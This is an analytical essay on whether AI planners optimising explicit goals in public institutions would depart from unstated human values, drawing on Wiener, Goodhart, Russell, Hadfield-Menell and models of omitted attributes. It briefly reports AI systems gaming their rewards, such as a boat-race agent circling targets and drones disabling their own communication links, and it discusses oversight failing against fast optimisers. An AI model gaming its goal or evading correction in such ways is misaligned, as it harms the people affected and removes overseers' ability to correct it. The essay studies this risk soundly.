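# Would an AI that runs public institutions by explicit goals depart from what people value?

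## The question and what would count as an answer

Governments use software to assess taxes, assign pupils to schools, check benefit claims and time traffic lights. An AI in charge of a public institution would also choose the policy, by searching for the rules that score best on some goal. That goal would have to be one it can compute. Critics worry that the AI could meet the goal and still produce results that the people living under it reject, because the goal left out things they care about but never wrote down. Some critics add that nobody could write such a goal for a whole society, since its members disagree about what matters.

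Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of its roads and tells it to cut the average journey time. People there make 90,000 trips a day by car, at 30 minutes each, and 10,000 on foot or by bus, at 40 minutes each, so the average is 31 minutes. The AI lengthens the green lights on main roads, shortens the pedestrian phases and sends the overflow down residential streets. Car trips fall to 26 minutes and trips on foot or by bus rise to 55. The average drops to 28.9 minutes, which is what the city asked for. Then 2,000 of the daily trips on foot or by bus stop, mostly because old people can no longer cross the road in time. Those trips are no longer counted, so the average falls again, to 28.4. Residents are furious that pensioners can't walk to the chemist, but nobody at city hall had written down that they should be able to.

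Average journey time is an *explicit goal*, an objective stated precisely enough for a machine to compute how well it is doing. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the city wants, something like a town that people can get around in. The pensioner's walk is a *tacit value*, something people care about but have not stated, and may notice only when a policy violates it. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how capably a system searches for outcomes that score well on its goal. A program that simulates ten million signal plans applies far more of it than an engineer who tries three, and is more likely to find the plan that keeps the pensioners at home. *Divergence* occurs when a system meets or improves its explicit goal while the outcome gets worse by the values of the people affected. *Goodhart's law* is the related observation that a measure tends to lose its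 link to what it measured once it becomes a target.

### Where the worry comes from

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave the worry its modern form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He reported that checkers programs could outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning, then imagined such machines with larger jobs. A machine that learned from a war game whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted could win under those rules at the cost of the country itself. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener argued that before people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they should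 make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning assumes that nobody can step in before the machine's action is complete, which is why a wrong purpose is dangerous in his account.

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a related idea through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of it that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property bust would have disturbed the figures anyway. Oddly, though, the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure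 is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it half as a joke, and by his own account he based it on limited observation of some countries over a few turbulent years. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, gave the version most people know, which is that a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him. Under Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. The distortion is the part that bears on public institutions run by explicit goals, because pupils lose out when a measure makes their school teach worse.

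*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a goal and its proxy can break, all of which could happen on the invented city's roads. If the score is M = G + noise, where G is what the city truly wants, then whoever picks the signal plan with the highest M is picking partly for lucky noise. The real gain will therefore fall short of the score, which is unavoidable with an inexact measure. The relationship between the score and the goal can also fail at extreme scores. For example, an average of 28 minutes may go with a pleasant town, and an average of 12 with a motorway through the middle of it. The planner's own intervention can break the link too, for instance by changing which trips count. Finally, other people can exploit the measure for their own goals. A delivery firm that works out how the AI allots green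 time could send empty vans down its favourite road to get more of it.

In the simple model with noise, choosing by the score still tends to leave the city better off, though by less than the figures indicate, so this case does not count as divergence. People end up worse off than before only if the search damages something they value.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described how that can happen without anyone cheating. Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI does what its makers asked, but in a way they did not foresee and would not have wanted. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles or brain chemistry, without making them happier.

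Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. Suppose a traffic signal in the city has a 90-second cycle, and cars wait during every second of pedestrian green. The score counts minutes but not whether a slow walker reaches the far kerb, and nine in ten trips are by car. Each second taken from pedestrians therefore improves the average, and the search stops only at the shortest phase the equipment allows. *Edge instantiation* distinguishes this problem from ambiguous wording. A vague instruction might lead to any of several odd results by chance, whereas the highest-scoring solution tends systematically to lie at an edge.

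### Four claims inside the worry

People who state the worry usually run several claims together. They need separate evidence, and a person may reasonably accept some and reject others.

1. Every explicit goal omits something people care about.
2. The omission is costly when a system optimises hard.
3. People disagree about what matters, so there is no neutral goal to write.
4. Ordinary correction, through complaints, courts, elections or repeal, would not repair the damage in time.

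Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of specifying our objectives completely and correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explains that people don't forbid the plans they would most hate because they never consider them. Someone who asks for help getting an aged mother out of a burning building, for example, does not think to forbid blowing the building up. This is a good explanation of why a first draft of a goal will have gaps, but it does not tell us how large the gaps are after a city has consulted, run a trial and redrafted. The claim that every goal omits something is also nearly empty unless it has some limit, since any goal for traffic omits the colour of the lamp-posts. The evidence needs to show that goals omit things for which people would willingly accept a lower score.

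An AI won't necessarily damage everything its goals leave out. If its goal is to cut journey times, it has no reason to change the lamp-posts, which don't affect those times, but it does have a reason to change the pedestrian phase at traffic lights. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's mechanism is obvious as it stands. The paper argues that it probably holds when the system drives its chosen variables to unusual values, but that things might be different if they need only reach plausible ones. A city that asked for an average journey of 30 minutes, and no better, would be asking for less optimisation than one that asked for the shortest possible average. A theorem on omitted attributes states such conditions exactly.

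An old objection is that a machine clever enough to run a city would know what the city meant by its instructions. *Superintelligence 12* replies that the machine would know, but that this would change nothing, because a machine whose goal is to produce smiles will pursue smiles, whatever its programmers had in mind when they asked for them. This reply is sound for a machine that maximises a fixed formula. It is weaker for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and has learned to act on what the speaker probably intended. Whether such systems do so reliably has to be tested by experiment.

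The claim about disagreement would hold even if the problem of omission were solved. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical work imagines one person instructing one machine, whereas a public system has to answer to many people with competing ideas of what is good. They ask which values should go in and who has the right to decide. The usual mathematical support is Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. But people can accept a goal that isn't neutral. Councils adopt contested budgets every year, and the losers mostly put up with them. The argument counts against an AI in particular only if writing the goal as a formula makes disagreement harder to live with than it already is.

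On correction, Wiener warned that human criticism of a fast machine may have no effect until long after it is relevant. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his limbs send back no information about where they are. An off switch is little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Russell, in remarks reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, has spoken of the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, goes further and claims that AI agents decide too fast for human oversight to be possible.

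That last step is too hasty, at least for public institutions. A machine may choose a tax schedule in a millisecond, but the treasury still takes a year to collect the tax, and a school timetable does no harm until September. Boston's school district withdrew an algorithm's timetable when parents protested. Correction is more likely to fail where damage builds up unseen, as with the people who stopped going out, or where it cannot be undone once someone notices. The argument depends heavily on correction failing. Someone could accept that goals omit things, that hard optimisation makes the omissions more harmful and that people will never agree, and still let an AI run the traffic lights, provided the council can see what is happening and can switch the AI off.

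### When a bad outcome is divergence

Plenty of computer systems have harmed people for reasons that have nothing to do with explicit goals. A case is evidence of divergence only if it meets three conditions:

- The system met its stated goal or improved on it.
- Informed people affected by the outcome reject it.
- Their objection is not to a bug, bad data or an unlawful calculation.

The goal condition excludes cases where the AI fails to achieve its goal. If it had made journeys slower, people's objections would tell us little about whether the goal was a good one. "Informed" means that the objectors know what the policy did and roughly what they would have to give up under the alternatives. Objecting to a rumour about the new signals is different from objecting to the signals themselves, and people who learn the details sometimes change their minds. The condition about bugs, data and law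 is the strictest, because it excludes many of the best-known scandals. Gabriel and Ghazavi use the phrase "social value misalignment" for algorithms that do not fit values such as fairness, and their examples include facial-analysis and healthcare tools that tend to work worse for women and non-white people. The harm is serious, but a tool that misreads some faces is failing at its own task for those people, and better data might fix it without changing the goal.

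The conditions also help classify looser examples. Brookings lists a market crash set off by trading algorithms, a video recommender that raised engagement by promoting controversy, and military simulations in which drones might disable their own communication links. The recommender is a plausible candidate, since Brookings says engagement did rise. The crash is doubtful until someone shows that the algorithms made the profits they were designed to make. The drone example does not qualify because the simulations had no public that could object to the drones' behavior.

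Even when a case meets all three conditions, it is still unclear what the objection means. The residents whose quiet street now carries the overflow traffic may be defending a value that nearly everyone in the city holds but nobody had thought to state, that children should be able to walk to school without crossing a stream of lorries. Or they may object only because the traffic had to go somewhere and was sent down their street, and would have kept quiet had it gone one street over. An outsider would find these hard to tell apart, because the people a policy harms are usually the first to notice that it violates a shared value.

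One can tell them apart by asking the drivers who gained whether they find the change acceptable now that they have seen the street, or by asking the objectors about an identical scheme in a town where they do not live. If the objection disappears once the lorries move to a neighbour's road, it was about who bears the burden. A lack of complaints can also mislead, because the people who stopped going out may never write to the council, though theirs is probably the stronger complaint.

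The difference determines which remedies are possible. Once somebody names a value that most people share, it can be added to the goal, for example as a minimum crossing time. Adding a term can't resolve a conflict of interest, because every weight on that term favours someone, so the dispute is a case of disagreement rather than omission. The losers' complaint may still be legitimate, but it is a poor example of a value that everybody held and nobody stated.

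### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. If a proof assumes that the values left out of an AI's goals compete for resources with the stated goals, and that the AI optimises without limit, someone still has to find out whether those assumptions hold in a benefits office. Surveys are the natural way to learn how far people disagree and which kinds of decision they would leave to a machine. They are poorly suited to tacit values, which respondents have not put into words, unless researchers show people concrete outcomes and record which ones they reject.

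An experiment is the cleanest way to trace harm to the goal itself, because the researcher can change the goal, hold everything else fixed and watch what follows. But the setting is artificial, and the citizens are often simulated. To simulate them, the researcher has to write down what they value, and the worry is that this cannot be done.

Measurements of deployed algorithms involve real people, often in very large numbers. But a dataset contains only what somebody thought to record, so a value left out of a system's goal may be left out of its evaluation for the same reason. Most deployed systems also do one narrow task under human managers, so an absence of disasters among them is weak evidence about a planner with wider powers. Case reports give the fullest account, including who objected, on what grounds, and how long the correction took. They don't provide a failure rate, though, because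 journalists and auditors seldom write about systems that people were happy with.

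## Arguments that institutions rely on values nobody has written down

Long before anyone proposed an AI planner, philosophers, economists and lawyers argued that institutions work only because the people in them supply knowledge and judgment that no document contains. If they were right, an AI that ran an institution from its documents alone, or from a goal distilled from them, would lack something the institution needs. The arguments differ over what that is and whether a machine could learn it.

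Suppose a benefits office has a rule that stops payments for 13 weeks to anyone with more than £10,000 in the bank on assessment day. A man who receives £150 a week has £3,500 in savings. His daughter dies, his neighbours collect £8,000 for the funeral, and assessment day falls while the money is still in his account. He now has £11,500, so the rule would cost him £1,950. The officer handling his file sees what the money is for and waives the rule. An AI whose explicit goal was to pay exactly what the rules allow would stop his payments, and it would have met its goal. Its data and code would be correct, but almost anyone who knew the facts, probably including whoever wrote the rule, would call the result absurd.

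### Knowing more than one can say

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, held that "we can know more than we can tell". People ride bicycles, for instance, without being able to explain how they stay upright. His view supports the argument that a system working only from a written goal will decide worse than officials do, because officials rely partly on skills they cannot state, and a written goal contains only what somebody could state. The Cosmos Institute essay *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since earlier meetings, but she takes it all in at once and could not list the cues.

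The conclusion follows only for a system that works from statements, because a machine can learn a skill that nobody can state. As the essay concedes, Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet self-driving cars now perform very well. Their makers did not need drivers to explain that skill, because software can learn from examples.

Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly a matter of seeing and moving, while the bank manager interprets what people mean. That may only make her job harder to learn. The essay's better argument is that somebody has to choose what goes into the training records, and a system trained on them can't learn from what they leave out. The records might include the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but not the handshake. If the benefits office's files hold balances but no reasons for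 them, no amount of training on those files will let an AI distinguish the bereaved father from other claimants with £11,500. The office could add a field for the source of the money, or let the AI ask him about it, but only once someone has realised that the source matters.

Polanyi's examples mostly concern skill and perception, which are ways of telling how things are. The officer has to know both a fact, that the £8,000 is funeral money, and a value, that it would be wrong to count it against him. Better data can supply the fact without supplying the value.

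### Hayek's case against planners, and what AI does to it

The economist Friedrich Hayek applied a similar idea to whole societies. He was writing in the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute over whether a planned economy could allocate resources sensibly. Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no genuine market prices for them, and so no rational way to compare production plans. Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, revising them whenever surpluses or shortages appeared. Hayek replied in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) with an argument about knowledge:

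1. Sensible allocation depends on facts about particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to drive home half empty.
2. Those facts lie scattered among millions of people, change quickly, and are often hard to put into words.
3. No central body can collect them in time to use them.
4. Therefore the people who have the facts should make the decisions, with prices to coordinate them.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) distinguishes Hayek's diagnosis, that useful knowledge is too scattered to centralise, from his claim about which institutions can cope with that. *Crowd Capital in Governance Contexts* (2017) quotes Hayek as saying that the problem arises in nearly all social phenomena, so his diagnosis covers schools and benefits offices too. His remedy, market prices, is harder to apply there, because nobody bids for benefits and no price shows how badly the father needs his £150.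 In public services, officials' discretion, complaints and appeals have to do much of what prices do in markets.

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) sorts objections to economic planning into moral, computational and epistemic ones. The epistemic objection is that a planner cannot know what to produce. The paper treats the computational problem as solved and proposes using machine learning to forecast demand where consumption changes slowly. This is plausible for rice and electricity. Cosmos Institute offers the Walkman as a counterexample. Sony launched it in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want it after it existed, so there was no earlier preference for a planner to collect. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning methods in simulation and acknowledges that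 its experiment does not yet include this kind of discovery. Tacit values pose the same difficulty if people learn what they care about only when a policy violates it.

The economist Acemoglu (2023) allowed that AI might have changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn that possibility into a model. Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. A café earns nothing without its manager's knowledge of local tastes. Everyone first chooses how much effort to invest, and they later split the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution to the groups it could join. In one case, the manager cannot pass her knowledge on. If she owns the café, the effort she puts into learning local tastes also raises what she could earn alone if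 talks with headquarters break down. If headquarters owns it, she has no such fallback and invests less, while headquarters' incentives are the same either way. Local ownership therefore produces more in total, which is Hayek's conclusion.

Now suppose AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Let λ be the factor by which joint control of both cafés multiplies the return on her effort, and α the fraction of the ordinary return that she could earn without headquarters. The formula for the split gives a weight of 1/6 to what she adds when working with headquarters, and 1/2 to what she adds when working alone. Apart from a term common to both cases, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, so it is stronger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, joint control would have to raise returns by more than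 60 per cent. Headquarters also invests more when it owns everything, so centralisation is better whenever this condition holds, and can be better even when it doesn't.

The model assumes that AI can codify what the manager knows. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented it at a workshop on transformative AI, where they agreed that codification has limits but said that the objection "fights the premise of the workshop". Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, for example in marketing and supply chains. AI could give that knowledge to the café owner, who might then no longer need the chain. He also has doubts about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

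Applying the model to public institutions is a larger step still, because the model assumes everyone agrees that a bigger surplus is better and leaves open only who should own what. A benefits office has no agreed surplus. A central AI with every fact about the father's account would still have to determine whether funeral money ought to count. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore weaken the claim that no central body could collect the facts, but they do little to solve the problem of unstated values.

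Centralised knowledge may also become outdated. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, assumes that people who work out decisions themselves learn about their own situation and add a little to what their community knows. In the model, tailored AI advice replaces that effort, so people contribute less. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the work, warns that society's useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. A benefits AI trained on past waivers would have a similar problem, because once it replaced the officers, nobody would grant new waivers for it to learn from. The result is theoretical, and an office could keep some officers deciding cases to provide new examples.

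### What planners lose when they simplify

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, opens with the example of forestry in Prussia and Saxony. From the late eighteenth century, foresters there who wanted steady revenue from timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, all the same age and easy to count. The first crop did very well, but later plantings grew much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which had never appeared in the foresters' accounts.

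Scott argues that a state can administer only what it can measure, so its officials record a simplified version of society. Officials with enough power then remake society to fit the record, and in doing so they often clear away informal practices and practical know-how that kept it working. The measured result may therefore improve for a while and then collapse, and people also lose things that nobody measured. Scott goes further than Polanyi and Hayek, whose planners only lack information, because his planners destroy some of what they failed to record. In the benefits office, neighbours who hear about the father's case might stop collecting for funerals, or give him cash to keep in a drawer.

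Scott chose disasters as his cases, and he did not think simplification alone caused them. The worst ones also required an excessive faith in scientific redesign, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. A city council that can be voted out is in a different position. Scott also granted that welfare systems depend on records, since nobody can pay a claimant who does not appear on any list. And an AI may not need to simplify as much as a forester did, because it can read the whole bank statement and the covering letter instead of a single balance. But one reader commenting on the Cosmos essay worried that, even if perfect planning is impossible, machine vision, sensors and language models could let states plan far more than they do now and do significant damage in the process.

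### Contracts that nobody can finish

Economists and lawyers call the problem of unwritten values the problem of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do and what each receives in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise leaves out exceptions that both parties take for granted, such as that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas and that the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

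The gaps have several causes. The parties cannot imagine every contingency, drafting costs time and money, and a court could not verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide once more is known. Business goes on because other things fill the gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems lack them:

1. No contract covers every case.
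2. Contracts work anyway because courts, social norms and the parties' good sense supply the missing terms.
3. A reward function, which sets how much each action in each situation is worth to an AI, is a contract that also fails to cover every case.
4. An AI that maximises its reward function takes no account of courts, norms or good sense.
5. Therefore it will do things that a person hired on the same terms would not do.

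Their example is a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it.

The officer in the benefits office behaves like the worker. Her rule book does not mention funerals, so she considers what a tribunal, her colleagues and the local newspaper would think of stopping the father's money. The theory also suggests why the rule has no exception for funerals. The people who wrote it may never have thought of one, or they may have worried that an exception for money held on someone else's behalf would tempt people to falsely claim that their savings belonged to others, and relied on officers to tell a real funeral from an invented one.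 In that case, replacing the officers with an AI that applies only the text changes the policy even though the written rules stay the same.

The argument's weakest point is its claim that the AI ignores everything outside its reward. This was a fair description of the systems Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind, such as a program that scored points in a boat race by circling the targets and never finishing. They think engineers might close the gap by building AI that predicts what a community would condemn in a given situation and counts that condemnation as a penalty. They think programming in a particular community's values would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, since the right answer keeps changing. Breaking a vase while moving boxes is acceptable if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred. Experiments could test whether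 language models can already tell such cases apart.

In contract theory, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part can pull effort away from the rest. They suggested that schools might do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay by test scores. Similarly, whoever sets an AI planner's goal could have it optimize less strongly for the number it can compute.

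Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A supervisor who may overrule the benefits AI, but whose screen shows only that a claimant is over the limit, has formal authority but not real authority.

### The case against the kindly officer

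The story of the officer makes human discretion look better than it is. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) described how teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy in practice, because they have too many clients and must choose whom to help properly. Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno (2000) found that such workers often saw themselves as acting for citizens rather than for the state, and based their decisions on their moral judgment of each person. A claimant who is polite, fluent and visibly grieving will probably do better than one who is none of these.

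Suppose 1,000 people a year fail the savings rule for absurd reasons, half of them locals and half recent immigrants. Officers waive the rule for 80 per cent of the locals and 40 per cent of the immigrants. They help 600 people, and 300 of the 400 they don't help are immigrants. An AI that applies the rule to everyone treats the two groups alike, but it makes those 600 people worse off and helps nobody. If the office trained the AI on past waivers instead, the AI would probably copy the officers' bias.

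On these figures, the unfairness is a reason to improve the waivers, perhaps by reviewing refusals or adding a funeral exception once the pattern is visible. But officers can also use discretion to refuse people who qualify, by losing forms or doubting honest answers. If they turned away more than 600 eligible people a year, and those losses were as serious, the rigid AI would do less harm overall. How often officials bend rules for people rather than against them has to be measured, and it probably varies a great deal between offices.

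### When the state no longer needs its people

The officer is also one of the people on whom the state depends. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence is a large part of why states serve the public at all. For the state, their argument runs as follows:

1. Modern states serve their people fairly well, but nothing in the nature of a state guarantees it.
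2. People influence the state openly, by voting for instance, and also because it needs them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI could produce most of the taxable wealth, do the work of administration and policing, and draft and interpret the law.
4. Governments will hand these jobs over, since AI promises cheaper and more predictable administration and rival states will be doing the same.
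5. A state that no longer needs its people has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to make it do so.
6. Therefore the state can drift away from what people want while the means of correcting it grow weaker.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters. These states live off oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues add that even totalitarian states have so far needed human agents, who can refuse orders. They think the drift could happen even if nobody wrote a bad goal and every AI followed its specification. Their argument therefore bears mainly on whether ordinary correction would repair the damage in time.

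In the benefits office, an officer who keeps seeing a rule produce absurd results can waive it, complain to her manager, talk to a journalist or resign. Managers can learn from these reactions that a rule is failing, although nobody designed the office to work that way. If an AI takes over, the office records each absurd refusal as a correct decision, and the father can only appeal. Managers may not learn of the problem until enough claimants have appealed, and people in mourning are not the most likely to do so.

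One objection is that voters and courts would remain. Kulveit and colleagues answer that democratic procedures might survive in form while politicians came to rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to word it and even what the law already is. This is a forecast, and they offer no measurements to support it. The idea that states look after only the people they need also has counterexamples. Retired people supply little labour and no soldiers, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway grew rich on oil and remained democratic. Defenders of the argument could answer that pensioners have working children, and that Norway was a democracy before it found the oil. Both answers suggest that established institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people, but they give little indication of what would happen if it didn't depend on them at all.

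A total loss is some way off, judging by the figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, which show that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. An AI that takes over one benefits office replaces its officials, but the state still needs taxpayers and soldiers. For today's institutions, the argument is therefore strongest about losing officials who notice errors and can refuse to carry them out, and much more speculative about the state as a whole.

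### When people adopt the measure

People may lose the values the goal left out, though the arguments so far have assumed that they keep those values and object when they see them violated. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this can happen in "Value Capture" (2024). A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. The number is clear and easy to compare with other people's, and it comes to dominate the person's reasoning. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up walking for the steps. The same can happen to whole communities. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how pressure on schools to raise standardised test scores narrows the options that parents and voters consider, until they debate scores and nobody puts forward the aim of educating creative or well-rounded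 citizens.

An AI could speed this up. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) reports simulations in which AI systems that made honest recommendations without coercion could still change people's goals drastically, even when their influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were very simple, so the result shows only that such drift is possible.

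Value capture makes divergence harder to detect, because parents who have come to care mainly about scores will tell a surveyor they are satisfied with a school that raises scores. To find the loss, a researcher would need a record of what the parents valued before they focused on scores, and would then have to explain why those earlier values should count for more than their present ones. People's values change all the time, often for the better, and a parent who has learned to take arithmetic seriously is not an example of value capture.

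Edelman and colleagues try to distinguish changes of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from drift under pressure or manipulation, and they think the usual ways of recording values cannot do this. A ranking of preferences treats compulsive scrolling and real interest alike, because both appear as hours on a website. Values written as plain text leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asked an AI told to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, it might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. Their alternative, "thick models of value", restricts what may count as a value. One such model includes only considerations that people attend to when they choose and that matter to them not only as a means to something else, so wanting money would not qualify. Others require that a value be tied to a real practice, hold up from several people's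 points of view, or improve on the value it replaces.

Their main working example comes from an earlier study led by Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first said she should not have one because the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they found they cared whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and an algorithm used those judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

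Interviews of this kind might do better than the savings rule. If people said that what matters is whether money is a claimant's own to live on, that principle would cover the funeral collection and also a case nobody had mentioned, compensation that a parent holds for an injured child. But the principle would emerge only if someone raised a similar enough case. The 89 per cent judged a procedure for guiding a chatbot, and might have been less willing to accept losing if the result had set their taxes. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

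The proposal also moves judgment to whoever decides what counts as a value. Cosmos Institute raises this objection to a related plan by Klingefjord and Joe Edelman, in which AI intermediaries would pay suppliers according to how much they benefit customers. The system would have to turn each person's rough idea of a good life into criteria it could assess, and most people would never inspect those criteria. Edelman and colleagues want recorded values to be open to inspection and challenge. This would help the father in the benefits office if someone with the authority to restore his payments heard the challenge before the 13 weeks were up.

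## Mathematical results on goals that leave something out

Russell remarked that an optimiser will "often" push neglected variables to extremes, without specifying when this happens or how much harm follows. Several researchers have since built models that answer both questions, under assumptions that fit some public institutions better than others.

### What happens to an attribute the goal omits

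*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine a goal and leaves it to work. The person values L attributes of the world, such as punctual buses or quiet streets, and a state s lists how much there is of each. The state's true value to the person, U(s), rises with every attribute. The machine's goal is a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute k also has a floor, bₖ, below which it can't fall. The machine moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

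Suppose the people of the invented city value four things equally: fast car journeys, punctual buses, easy crossings and quiet streets. Each has a score of zero or more, and true value is the sum of the scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so each further point on a score uses up more of this limit than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same limit for an imaginary content recommender. The city starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with terrible traffic, late buses and very pleasant walking. Its value is 16, and the squares already add up to 100.

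The council tells an AI to maximise the first two scores and doesn't mention the others. If the AI raises those two together and takes equally from the other two, the city passes through these states:

| Cars, buses, crossings, quiet | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5, 6.5, 2.8, 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
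| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The AI benefits the city for a long time, because the traffic was so bad that most people would accept slightly worse crossings to fix it. Value peaks at 20, the most the limit allows, then falls while the AI's score keeps rising. The city ends up worse off than it began only after the score passes 14, out of a possible 14.14. Raising the score by that last 1 per cent lowers value by almost two points, because crossings that are already poor use few resources, and ruining them completely frees very little for cars.

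By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if the AI settles at a state s*, then s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k, so everything the goal left out is at its minimum. Suppose the AI had stopped with crossings still above their minimum. It could make them slightly worse and spend the freed resources on the buses, which would raise its score, so it would not have settled there. The argument works for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, so the council can't avoid this result by choosing a different two attributes.

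The result depends on C rising with every attribute, so that more of anything leaves less for everything else. This is true of seconds of green light, but not of the colour of the lamp-posts. The model also assumes a single true value function, so it doesn't account for disagreement among residents.

### When the loss has no limit

The city's value can't fall below 14.1 on this path, because crossings and quiet streets have a floor of zero and the AI can't reduce them further once they reach it. Testing a lower floor would require a different resource limit. The current one uses squares, and the square of a negative number is positive, so an AI would gain nothing by pushing crossings below zero.

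In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where value is x + y and the attributes must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Let x be the buses and y the crossings. If neither can fall below zero, an AI that maximises x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a value of about 4.25. If y can fall to −10, perhaps because people now die at the crossings, x ends at about 4.32 and value at about −5.7. If y can fall to −100, x is still about 4.32, but value is about −95.7. Lowering the floor on y from 0 to −100 raises the AI's own score, x, by less than 0.08.

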